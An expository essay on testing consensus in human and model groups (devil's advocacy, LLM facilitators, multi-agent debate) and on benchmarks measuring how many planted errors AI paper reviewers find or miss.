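A group may never discuss some relevant facts. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which a group can identify the best option only by combining facts that different members hold. In a made-up example, three people choose between three job candidates, and the best candidate is the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Everyone sees the same four ratings for each candidate, and each person has two more that the others can't see.

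| "Exceptional" ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the four that everyone sees | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Among Anna's two | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Among Ben's two | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Among Carla's two | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Among all ten | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Anna prefers B, Ben prefers C and Carla prefers A, each by three ratings to two among those they can see. Candidate A is clearly the best when all ten ratings are counted, but comes last on the four that everyone sees. If the group mostly discusses those four, Carla will probably give up her preference for A.

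Every detail in a report of that discussion could be accurate, so a reviewer could check each rating it mentions and find nothing wrong. The mistake is the hidden assumption that the group has discussed everything relevant that anyone knows.

Real groups talk more about what everyone already knows than about what only some members know. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes several causes from earlier research. People struggle to keep track of many facts about several options, quieter members don't reveal what they know, and groups settle on a favourite before weighing the alternatives.

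The agreement then becomes an argument in its own right. Suppose three people each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they judge independently and all agree, the chance that they're right is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3+0.3^3}\approx93\%$$

If two of them just followed the first, it's still 70%. The show of hands looks the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to find out how people reached their views. (The agents that unanimously endorsed the false OpenSSL flaw are an extreme example of votes that added little evidence.)

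### Assigned and sincere dissent

Researchers have compared three procedures for group decisions. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks the group's preferred plan. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a rival plan on opposing assumptions, and the group debates both plans. In a consensus procedure, members talk until everyone can accept the result.

For the clinics, a devil's advocate would look for weaknesses in the case for reminders. In a dialectical inquiry, someone might assume that Northside's new online cancellation system caused the fall in missed appointments, and propose spending the money on that system instead.

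An assigned critic seems to be better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite Schwenk's 1990 summary of the research, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise write that both techniques had improved group performance in past research, compared with expert-based approaches that involved no conflict. This comparison is a fairly weak test, since a group that discusses a question freely may also do better than one that accepts expert advice unchallenged.

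A group may benefit more from a rival plan than from an attack on its own. Dialectical inquiry presents a rival plan, while devil's advocacy only criticizes the existing one. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments with a business simulation game, one with final-year business students and one with experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positioning than devil's advocacy or consensus, possibly because a group whose plan has just failed still needs a course of action, and a rival plan provides one. Participants were also more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with the other two methods, which contradicted earlier experiments.

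In 2002, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey published a direct comparison between assigned and sincere dissent. They studied a common fault of groups that agree, the tendency to look mainly for information that supports the option they already prefer. The participants were 201 employees and managers, in groups of three. In some groups, all three members had individually favoured the same option, while in others one member had disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate.

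Sincere disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information. This makes sense because a member who prefers another option has a reason to look for information that supports it, while a devil's advocate has to imagine what that person would look for.

Assigned dissent can therefore be better than no dissent but worse than sincere dissent. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, summarise research on why people find it difficult to play devil's advocate. Advocates struggle to argue for things they don't believe, so their arguments can be superficial or unpersuasive. They also risk being disliked or isolated for constantly opposing their colleagues.

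The comparison is more useful to someone putting a group together than to someone facing a group that already agrees, which may have no sincere dissenter left. But some members may have agreed in public while disagreeing in private, so it's worth looking for a real objection before assigning someone to invent one.

### Using a language model as the group's critic

A language model can take on the unpopular role of critic without social consequences because it doesn't have to work with the group afterwards. Han and Martelaro describe an early test by Chiang and colleagues in 2024, in which a model challenged the conclusions of teams predicting risks. The teams examined the information more carefully, and their decisions could improve under the right conditions.

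Córdova and colleagues ran a larger experiment with a hidden-profile task much like the one above. They recruited 414 people online, put them in 138 groups of three, and asked each group to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each member saw six ratings per candidate, two of which the others couldn't see. The groups discussed the choice by text for at least five minutes. Each member then voted separately, and all three earned a bonus if they all chose the right candidate.

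In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation and could step in. After a new message, it scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be:

1. Summarise the discussion so far.
2. Encourage a quiet member to contribute.
3. Play devil's advocate by presenting another candidate.

The third scored higher when people agreed quickly and nobody objected. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote the message, and the software sent it unless someone had posted in the meantime. Some groups had one shared facilitator, while in others each member received private messages. The model had no access to the ratings or the right answer, except for what members mentioned in the chat.

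| Result | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three chose the right candidate | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Private ratings of the right candidate that members shared, out of 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Both kinds of facilitator improved decisions by a large and statistically significant amount. Only the shared facilitator significantly increased the number of private ratings that people revealed, and even those groups left more than half unmentioned. Private messages may have worked differently, since groups that received them repeated information everyone already had about half as often as groups without a facilitator, for the same number of messages and topics.

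How much of this was due to the devil's advocate is unknown. Nearly everyone with a facilitator received a summary, most also saw a devil's advocate message, and some received encouragement to speak. Córdova and colleagues didn't test the three separately.

The groups also didn't start out in agreement. Each member rated a different candidate highest, as in the example with Anna, Ben and Carla, so the facilitator had to keep the group from settling too early. Changing the minds of three people who start with the same wrong answer is probably harder.

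In the experiment, a group counted as right only if its vote was unanimous. Groups with a facilitator had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously, and they sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement. Part of their improvement may therefore have come from reaching agreement rather than from better judgement.

The size of that part depends on how often groups agreed without a facilitator. If half of them had voted unanimously, quadrupling the odds would raise that to about 80%, and the share of unanimous votes that were right would have risen only from 65% to about 70%. If 70% had voted unanimously, the share that were right would have risen from 47% to about 62%. This share matters when a facilitator is used to test a consensus, because it shows how far to trust a group that agrees.

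Participants' ratings of the facilitator were a poor measure of how well it worked. They rated the shared version higher on seven of eight questions, although the private version produced just as many right decisions. The two versions did not differ significantly on the remaining question, which asked whether the facilitator had raised useful alternatives or counterarguments. People in all three conditions gave similar ratings to the group's discussion and to the effort the task took.

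A written list of questions might provide some of the benefit without a model. Han and Martelaro asked 45 design students, working alone, to redesign a website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, some students reviewed their own work without help. Others read step-by-step instructions for considering conflicts between the people affected, and the rest received objections from an AI agent that played those people.

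Both the instructions and the agent led students to reconsider more and make more improvements than simple review did. The agent raised more conflicting perspectives than the instructions did, and the students who used it generated and discarded more ideas. The study measured how much the students changed, not whether the changes improved the website.

### Speaking for the most junior member

In many organisations, someone already disagrees but has good reason to keep quiet. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could help such people. They put 96 people in Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one. The seniors also evaluated the junior, who believed that part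 of the payment depended on the evaluation.

Each group made one decision without AI and another with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted its own counterarguments after every eight messages, mostly as questions. In the other half, the junior could also message the model privately. The model reworded these messages and posted them as its own, so the seniors couldn't tell whether an objection came from the junior. The seniors didn't know the junior could do this.

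| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the experience overall | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay was supposed to protect the juniors, but they felt less safe and more marginalised with it. Interviews suggest why. Seniors tended to dismiss the objections because they seemed to come from a machine, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors watched the group ignore a view they sincerely held and couldn't defend it without revealing that they had written it. They also had to wait for the model's next turn, and the discussion could move on before then.

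The fall in safety was probably larger than the table suggests. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, had reported on 12 groups that received only the AI's own counterarguments, and the juniors' scores match so closely that these are probably the same groups. Their juniors averaged 3.67 for safety without AI and 4.08 with it, which wasn't a statistically significant change. If the groups are the same, the other 12 juniors must have averaged about 4.83 without AI, and the relay brought them down to 3.17. (It also means that the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence that counterarguments raise satisfaction.)

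None of this shows whether the decisions improved, because the tasks had no right answer. The groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. When the AI raised its own counterarguments, juniors were happier with the discussion and the outcome, but the decisions hardly changed. An organisation that only surveyed its staff could easily mistake that satisfaction for a successful challenge to the consensus.

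The experiment gives some reason not to disguise a person's objection as a machine's. A chair could instead read out written objections without names and make clear that they came from members. Lee and colleagues didn't test this, and in a group of four the others might guess who wrote them, but nobody could dismiss them as coming from an AI.

### Groups of models

Developers also have several models discuss a question and settle on an answer, a method often called multi-agent debate. Models face no career risk for disagreeing, but agreement can still spread among them without good reason.

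Suppose five models answer a question separately. Three choose a wrong answer, B, and two choose the right one, C. Each model then sees all five answers. One of the two models that chose C switches to B because most of the others chose it. The last model now sees four answers for B instead of three, and it switches in the next round. The group is unanimous, but no model has produced any new evidence. Someone who reads only the final round can't tell that the first vote was three to two.

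This may help explain why a simple majority vote beat discussion in the tests by Huang and colleagues. But if the models share a misconception, even the three original votes may provide little more information than one.

*Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related fault, called silent agreement, in two systems where models play a team of doctors. The models reached a final answer without meaningful discussion on 61% to 89% of hard medical questions, depending on the system and the question set.

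Wang and colleagues also report that silent agreement accounted for 62% to 91% of the systems' wrong answers, and treat this as a sign that it does harm. But silent agreement may also have produced most of the right answers. In the MedAgents system, it produced 64.0% of all answers on one set and 61.9% of the wrong ones, so answers reached silently were slightly less likely to be wrong than discussed ones. The other system better supports their view, because silent agreement produced 61.0% of all its answers and 68.1% of the wrong ones.

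One remedy is the Catfish Agent, a model assigned to disagree. The name comes from a story that a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps them moving and alive. A moderator model first rates the question's difficulty. On an easy question, the Catfish Agent only criticises the moderator's diagnosis. On a harder one, other models first give separate answers, and the Catfish Agent then joins their discussion and challenges weak reasoning or overlooked diagnoses. The faster the others agree, the more forcefully it objects. The discussion stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if two challenges in a row fail to produce real disagreement.

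In one example, a team was considering two similar drugs for a woman with kidney disease. The Catfish Agent, in the role of a kidney specialist, objected that neither drug dealt directly with her high blood pressure. It asked how the team would lower her blood pressure without raising her potassium, and suggested a different drug. This challenge is useful because the team can answer it with a specific treatment. Asking "Are you sure?" would have pressed the team just as hard without giving it anything to check.

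The cleanest test compared versions of the system on one set of hard questions, with GPT-4o playing every role.

| Version | Accuracy | Silent agreement on medium-difficulty questions |
|---|---|---|
| No Catfish Agent | 36% | 21 of 34 |
| Advising the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 |
| In the team only | 44% | 10 of 30 |
| In both places, with a neutral tone | 45% | 10 of 43 |
| In both places, with an adjusted tone | 50% | 6 of 35 |

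The steady rise is encouraging, but the whole-number percentages suggest a set of only 100 questions. If so, the 95% interval for the 14-point gain is about 0 to 28 points, treating the two runs as independent, and the 5-point gain from adjusting the tone could easily be chance. The number of medium-difficulty questions also changed from run to run, so the last column doesn't compare the same questions.

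The comparison also does not show that disagreement helped, because the Catfish Agent makes the other models think for longer too. A version with an extra but agreeable participant would have been a good control. On the same set, a method that automatically searches for a good way to combine model calls reached 48% with GPT-4o. A stronger model, o3-mini, scored 53% on its own and 62% with the Catfish Agent. All of these models are now old, so the differences between versions matter more than the scores.

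A dissenter that helps on hard questions could do harm on easy ones. If a group is right a share $a$ of the time, and a dissenter leads it to correct a share $r$ of its wrong answers and abandon a share $s$ of its right ones, then

$$\text{change in accuracy}=r(1-a)-sa$$

Suppose $r$ is 28% and $s$ is 10%. These rates are made up, but they reproduce the rise from 36% to 50%. At the same rates, a dissenter would lower a group's accuracy from 95% to about 87%, because the group has few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. The dissenter would neither help nor hurt a group that starts at about 74%. The real rates would presumably change with the questions, but a group that is usually right needs a dissenter who seldom talks it out of a right answer. Requiring evidence for every objection is one way to achieve this.

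Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, give a reason for caution about giving a confident critic more weight than a hesitant one. They had one copy of GPT-4o-mini argue for a score for a student's essay and another challenge the argument. They measured confidence by recording the probability that the model had given to each word or part of a word it chose. GPT-5-mini then judged the quality of the reasoning.

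Confidence was a weaker sign of quality for the critic than for the model that made the case, with average correlations of 0.18 and 0.34 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). It was also worse for the critic at separating seriously flawed responses from the rest. Given one random response of each type, confidence would rank them correctly 63% of the time for the critic and 80% for the other model, compared with 50% for guessing.

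The critic was also less confident in general, by about 5 percentage points through the middle of a response. A system that weighted models by confidence would therefore tend to favour the model defending the existing view. This is an inference, because Keramati and colleagues didn't test such a system or report whether the final scores were right. They also tried many measures of confidence and kept the strongest correlations, which probably makes all of these figures too high.

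### A procedure for testing a consensus

The steps below draw on these experiments, but some of the details are judgement. They work for a group of people or of models.

1. Collect each member's view separately, before any further discussion.
2. Trace the reasons back to the evidence, and identify anything on which all of them depend.
3. Decide what result would change the decision, and write it down.
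4. Assign someone to argue against the view, preferably a member who already disagrees.
5. Carry out the check, then vote separately again.

First, each board member could write down their choice, their main reason and where that reason came from. They should also answer "What do you know about this that the others may not?" Here are some made-up replies.

| Member | Reason for supporting reminders | Source |
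|---|---|---|
| Chair | Missed appointments fell by a quarter | Northside's records |
| Finance director | The savings would cover the cost | A forecast based on Northside's records |
| Head nurse | Fewer appointment slots go unused | Northside's staff |
| Patients' representative | The other three know more about this | The other three |

The board has four votes in favour, but all its evidence comes from one clinic over the same few months. In reply to the extra question, the patients' representative mentions that another clinic tried reminders last year and gave up because so many phone numbers were out of date. The representative had assumed that everyone knew. With models, the equivalent is to save each model's answers from its own fresh session, so that any early split stays on record even if the models later vote unanimously.

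The board should examine the evidence from Northside first, because everything depends on it. Suppose the clinic began sending reminders in February and introduced online cancellation in April. The board could agree that if missed appointments had not fallen by the end of March, it will try reminders at two more clinics before deciding on the rest. Writing this down before anyone looks at the monthly figures makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

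The dissenter then makes the best case that online cancellation caused the fall and proposes an alternative plan. If one of the separate replies contained a real doubt, the person who wrote it is the best choice for this role, if they are willing. Otherwise the board can assign an outsider or a language model, and should say openly which it is. In a group of models, any model that changes its answer should have to cite the evidence for the change, and "most of the others disagree" shouldn't count.

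Suppose the monthly records show 200 missed appointments in January, 204 in March and 155 in May. Under the rule, the board tries reminders at two more clinics first, and nobody has to judge whether the dissenter argued well.

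## Measuring what reviewers find and miss

When a reviewer reports no problems, the text may be sound, or the reviewer may have missed every error in it. Testing the reviewer on text with planted errors helps show which is more likely.

### How to run a test

The health authority could test a reviewer like this before relying on it.

1. Collect reports that experts consider sound and that the reviewer can't have seen. For a model, they should be newer than its training data.
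2. Make copies, plant a few errors in each, and record the place, type and severity of every error.
3. Keep an unaltered copy of each report.
4. Give the reviewer every copy in a fresh session, with the same instructions.
5. Have someone who doesn't know which reviewer wrote the findings compare them with the record.
6. Check the findings about the unaltered copies one by one, since some may be real errors that the experts missed.

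The type and severity of errors matter because an average detection rate can mislead. A reviewer that finds every misprint but no false conclusions would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of each.

The unaltered, or clean, copies show how often the reviewer objects to sound work. Altered copies are less useful for this because a finding that matches no planted error may still be correct. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such tests, notes that precision, calculated as the share of findings that match known errors, isn't the same as the share that are true.

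A test also needs many errors to estimate a reviewer's detection rate precisely. If a reviewer finds 15 of 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 51% to 91%. If it finds 75 of 100, the interval narrows to about 65% to 83%.

Even a precise detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the errors were chosen, because it depends on how hard they are to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in psychology papers, and models found his first set so easily that the test was useless for comparing them. He made the next sets harder, partly by deleting information instead of inserting mistakes.

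### Planted errors and natural ones

Someone who plants an error usually changes one passage and leaves the rest alone. If the clinic report has 40% in its summary and 25% in its table, a reviewer can notice the mismatch. An author who miscounts the missed appointments will put the wrong count in the table, summary and recommendation, and nothing in the report will contradict it. So planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. They can also be harder to find if the people running the test discard every error that models find easily.

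The mix of errors in a test may also differ from the mix in real reports. Suppose a reviewer finds 90% of arithmetic errors and 10% of unsupported conclusions. On a test with equal numbers of each, it scores 50%. On real reports with nine unsupported conclusions for every arithmetic error, it would find only 18% of the errors. Litvak spread his test errors evenly across categories, and he considers the most important limitation of his test to be that their relation to real errors is unknown.

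Studies of published papers help only partly. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on a language model on 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, 54% of them in mathematics and formulas, 31% in the text, and the rest in tables, figures and cross-references. But these figures count only the mistakes that the checker detected, so if it seldom notices unsupported conclusions, they will look rare even if they are common.

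Litvak suggests correcting such counts with detection rates from planted errors. If a checker finds 50 wrong formulas and normally detects half of them, there are probably about 100. If it also finds 10 unsupported conclusions but normally detects only a tenth of them, there are probably about 100 of those too. The correction doesn't work for any kind of error that no reviewer finds, because scaling up a count of zero still gives zero.

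Other researchers use errors that people have already admitted. Son and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, used 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, and concluded that models fell well short of dependable checking. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used withdrawn papers, but withdrawal notes often don't identify the exact error, as Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FLAWS*. Somebody had already noticed every error in these collections, so the collections may leave out the kinds that people overlook.

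In *SciReview*, a specialist in the subject plants a few plausible conceptual errors in a research text and writes down why each is wrong. This should produce more natural errors than automatic editing, but a specialist has to work on every text.

### Thirty papers and twelve reviewers

The most detailed test so far is *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues. They chose 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all newer than the training data of the models they used. For each paper they prepared a clean copy and three altered ones. Each altered copy contained four errors, one of each type, and each type appeared at three severities, one per copy. That would make 360 errors, but one paper had too few equations for the three mathematical errors, which left 357.

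| Type | Example of a subtle error | Example of a blatant error |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | A percentage quoted from another paper changes from 14.3% to 16.5% | A cited upper limit on the energy of cosmic-ray protons becomes a lower limit |
| Numbers | A count of galaxies in a table changes from 47,279 to 47,269 | The abstract mentions 140 dwarf galaxies and the body 14 |
| Mathematics | A plus sign in a minor term becomes a minus sign | A formula adds a mass to pure numbers |
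| General | "Effect" becomes "affect" | The abstract contradicts the body about how much computing a method needs |

Language models made these edits, and a program rejected any edit that left the text unchanged, altered a reference's identifier or stopped the file from compiling.

Six of the twelve reviewers were made by giving three single models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two prompts each. One prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee's report, and the other was 978 lines of detailed instructions. Two more reviewers were Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same two prompts and the ability to run programs and download papers. The other four were three publicly available reviewers and Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves. Skepthical combines models from three companies, tests formulas and numbers with software, and has to retrieve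 cited papers and compare them with the claims.

The table gives detection rates in percent, with astrophysics before the slash and machine learning after it.

| Reviewer and prompt | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 11.9 / 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 36.7 / 43.9 |
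| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 60.5 / 63.9 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61.3 / 81.1 |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 9 / 16 | 42 / 42 | 19 / 24 | 44 / 56 | 28.8 / 34.4 |
| Claude Code, detailed | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61.0 / 73.3 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 70.6 / 76.7 |

With the same one-sentence prompt, the shares of errors that GPT-5.5 and Gemini found differed by 49 percentage points in astrophysics and 53 in machine learning. Detailed instructions narrowed the gap, mostly by helping the weaker models. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free public service, found 40.7% of the astrophysics errors. Two small open models trained to review papers found under 3% of the errors in each field, so a product's label is a poor guide to what it detects.

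Claude Code scored 32 points higher in astrophysics and 39 points higher in machine learning with the detailed instructions than with the one-sentence prompt. The astrophysics records show that with the one-sentence prompt, it read the paper and replied without running any programs, although it could have. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts. With the one-sentence prompt, it found fewer errors than Claude Opus 4.7 did in a single response without tools. The more thorough reviews cost about $1.73 per paper instead of $0.33 and took about nine minutes instead of a minute and a half.

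Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word prompt that mainly named the four kinds of error and gave a short example of each. In Claude Code, it produced most of the gain from the 978-line prompt, with 24 of the 32 points in astrophysics and 32 of the 39 in machine learning. But in astrophysics, 17% of its findings on clean copies were wrong, compared with 7% for the one-sentence prompt and 3.5% for the detailed one. So in astrophysics, the short checklist was enough to make the agent look for errors, but the longer instructions made it more careful about what it reported.

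#### Looking up the cited papers

Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and none of the other eleven systems found more than 27%. Claude Code had access to the same online archive but never retrieved a cited paper. This is good evidence for requiring reviewers to retrieve cited papers instead of leaving it optional.

In machine learning, however, Skepthical's 53% was no better than the 58–60% of the best systems that relied on knowledge already in their models. Part of the reason is that a reader familiar with the field could reject more of the errors there without opening the source, for example when a famous method was credited to the wrong paper. One model classified 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning as this kind, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues calculated that this difference accounts for about a quarter of the single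 models' improvement from astrophysics to machine learning. The models also did better on each kind of error in machine learning, apparently because their knowledge of that literature is better.

Even when retrieval was required, about half the citation errors went undetected. Skepthical first checks about one claim per 10,000 characters, to a maximum of ten, and then checks up to three more that look suspicious. In astrophysics, the most common reason its citation checker failed was that it had never selected the altered claim.

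#### False alarms

The study's "false-positive rate" is the share of a reviewer's findings that are clearly wrong when it reviews clean copies. Excluding the two small open models, the rate was below 9% for every system in astrophysics. In machine learning, it was below 10% for six of nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the other three, which were the single models with detailed instructions.

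Findings about mathematics made up half of all false alarms. Among the stronger systems, 30% of the mathematics findings were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of findings about general issues.

The share of findings that are wrong can rise even when a reviewer raises fewer false alarms. On the machine-learning papers, detailed instructions cut GPT-5.5's false alarms from 12 to 9. They also cut its total findings from 131 to 69, so the share that was wrong rose from 9% to 13%.

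#### How far to trust the figures

Three models from different companies did nearly all of the judging, deciding whether each review had found each planted error. One of the three also reread the paper in doubtful cases. Their verdicts were unanimous 93.5% of the time and showed no sign of bias towards reviewers from their own company. One of the researchers checked 132 decisions about one astrophysics paper, without knowing the panel's verdicts or which system had written each review, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published detection rates may be slightly high.

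The false-alarm figures are less certain because nobody checked them by hand. A model first filtered out tentative objections, and ambiguous verdicts didn't count as false. The judging models agreed much less on whether a general finding was false than on whether a review had found a planted error. Skepthical's own mathematics module also judged the mathematical findings, some of which it had helped write, and this may have made Skepthical look better.

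Skepthical's lead over other systems needs similar caution, because its developers ran the test and the four types of error match its four modules. The match doesn't fully explain the lead, since the developers froze the software before the astrophysics papers appeared, and only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors it found in them showed up in its mathematics section. But its 9-point lead over GPT-5.5 in astrophysics shrinks to less than 2 points, and is no longer statistically significant, if GPT-5.5 gets the 471-word prompt.

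Some of the subtle errors may have been impossible to find. The abstract of the paper with the altered galaxy count gives only an approximate total, about 290,000, so a change of ten doesn't contradict it. The severity labels also don't always match how hard the errors are to find. Among general errors in machine learning, the stronger reviewers found 71% of the subtle ones, which include typos, but only 45% of the middle group, which includes results that don't fit the stated method and references to evidence that isn't in the paper.

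Each set covers 15 papers of no more than 20 pages. Every altered copy contained four errors, and a reviewer might behave differently with only one. The severity of the other three errors did not measurably affect whether a reviewer found a given error, but the study had no single-error copies for comparison.

### Errors that undermine the argument

Xi and colleagues planted 713 serious errors in machine-learning papers. To create each error, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro listed a paper's central claims and edited the text to undermine one of them. Fresh sessions of the same model then removed errors that looked too easy and tried to find the rest. The researchers discarded every error that the model found. Only 5% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of Gemini's passed all the checks.

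Each reviewer could return up to ten suspicious passages, ranked by importance. GPT-5 did best, but it listed the planted error only 39.1% of the time and ranked it first only 9% of the time. People checked 118 of the planted errors and judged 110 to be real scientific errors, so faulty test items explain little of the low score. The filtering explains more, because it removed the errors that would have raised the score.

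In the final test, GPT-5 found 31% of the errors that it had planted and then missed during filtering. The final test's more lenient scoring may explain some of this, but a model can also notice an error on one reading that it missed on another. Litvak saw no benefit from repeated readings when he ran general-purpose models three times.

The same model, GPT-5, did better on a different set of errors. For *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models plant 10 to 20 errors from eight categories in each of 220 papers. On 46 of these papers, GPT-5 found 51.4% of the errors in a single pass and about 62% when it went through the sections separately with a shared record of the whole paper. Exaggerated claims and slanted wording were generally harder to detect than explicit contradictions or flaws in a method's logic.

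Dycke and Gurevych (2025) reported a much bleaker result in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They broke the link between evidence and conclusion in copies of 133 papers. Overstatement was again one of the faults. For example, a system that had outperformed certain earlier methods was now said to outperform all existing ones. They also made copies with harmless changes, such as British spelling. Twelve automatic reviewers then reviewed the originals and both kinds of copy.

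A reviewer that notices faulty reasoning should give the damaged copies more comments about soundness, fewer positive remarks and lower scores than the harmless ones. None of the twelve reviewers showed a statistically significant difference on any of these measures. To check that the method could detect a difference, Dycke and Gurevych added an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted fault and lowered its score, and the method did detect a difference for that reviewer.

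The experiment doesn't show that the reviewers missed every fault. It measured average changes in the reviews, so a review that replaced one criticism with another could look much the same. The reviews also varied a lot between copies that differed only in spelling or layout, which makes a small effect hard to see. The models were mostly weaker than those in the 2026 tests, and they were asked to write a review rather than search for errors. In Alharbi's manuscript audit, that difference in task alone changed the detection rate considerably.

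#### What more reviewers add

Newer tests report higher detection rates. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. Their best configuration found 71.6% of the errors, and six models together found 83.3%. When they let the public use a review system, favourable votes on its comments outnumbered unfavourable ones by 1.44 to 1. People complained most about false alarms and trivial objections.

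Litvak's results were similar. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors in his test, the weakest system found 30, and all the systems together found 93. Refine.ink, a commercial reviewer that cost about $50 per paper, found only 57, but it found the most errors that the other systems missed.

Combining reviewers also gives the reader more findings to sort through. The eleven systems in Litvak's main results returned 3,641 findings on ten papers, or about 364 per paper including duplicates. He didn't measure how many were correct. GPT-5.5 alone returned 512 findings and caught 71 planted errors.

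All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the information about preregistration (a public record of a study's plan, made in advance) and the statement that the paper reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked, so a careful reviewer would have asked about them. Tu and colleagues found that models detect missing ethical disclosures relatively easily, so some omissions are evidently easier to find than others. A language model matched the systems' findings to Litvak's planted errors, and he checked only a sample of the matches, so small differences between the systems are weak evidence that one is better than another.

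### A cryptography paper that lost its main claim

Planted errors can't show whether a model will find a mistake that experts have made and overlooked, but at least one model has found such a mistake. zkSecurity's *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* describes the case, which Google Research included in a collection of examples of scientific work done with its Gemini models.

Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev had posted a paper called *SNARGs for NP from LWE*. A SNARG is a short proof that someone can check without exchanging messages with whoever produced it. Guan and Yogev claimed to have built one for NP, a very broad class of problems, assuming only that a problem called learning with errors (LWE) is hard to solve. Cryptographers think this problem is hard even for quantum computers, and a computation could in principle prove the assumption false. Earlier constructions depended on idealised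 models, assumptions that nobody can test in that way, or tools too demanding to implement. Other cryptographers celebrated the result.

A few days later, Guan announced that the paper contained an error that she and Yogev didn't know how to fix. They removed the main claim and kept some of the other results. Gemini had found the error. Guan and Yogev co-wrote Google's account, and their response to the finding is the best evidence that it was correct.

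The prompt told Gemini to review the paper, then criticise its own review, and to do both twice. Google hasn't released the exact model or part of the prompt. Gemini also raised less relevant objections, and according to zkSecurity, Google's account doesn't make clear whether any were false. There was no comparison with a single review, so it's unclear whether the self-criticism helped. In its own security audits, zkSecurity has had better results when a different agent or model does the second review, but it treats this as an open question.

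The case shows that a model can find a decisive error in work at the edge of a specialised field. We can't calculate a detection rate from one published success, because we don't know how many errors the same method missed in other papers. Human readers had only had the paper for a few days, and some might have found the error later.

### Which errors reviewers find

The grouping below is a judgement based on these tests. It applies to strong models from 2025 and 2026, and a weak reviewer may miss everything in the table.

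| How often | Kind of error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably found | Numbers that plainly contradict each other | GPT-5.5 found every blatant numerical error in both fields with the one-sentence prompt |
| Sometimes found | Small numerical discrepancies | With the same prompt, GPT-5.5 found 42% and 47% of the subtle ones |
| Sometimes found | Wrong formulas | The stronger reviewers averaged between 40% and 64%, depending on field and severity |
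| Sometimes found | Errors that undermine a central claim | GPT-5 found 39% after Xi and colleagues had removed the easy ones |
| Usually missed | Slightly misquoted sources | The stronger reviewers averaged 9% in astrophysics and 22% in machine learning |
| Usually missed | Missing information that leaves no contradiction behind | All the systems struggled with Litvak's omissions, and none found seven of them |
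| Usually missed | Conclusions that go beyond the evidence, when the reviewer only has to write a general review | Dycke and Gurevych found no significant effect on the reviews |

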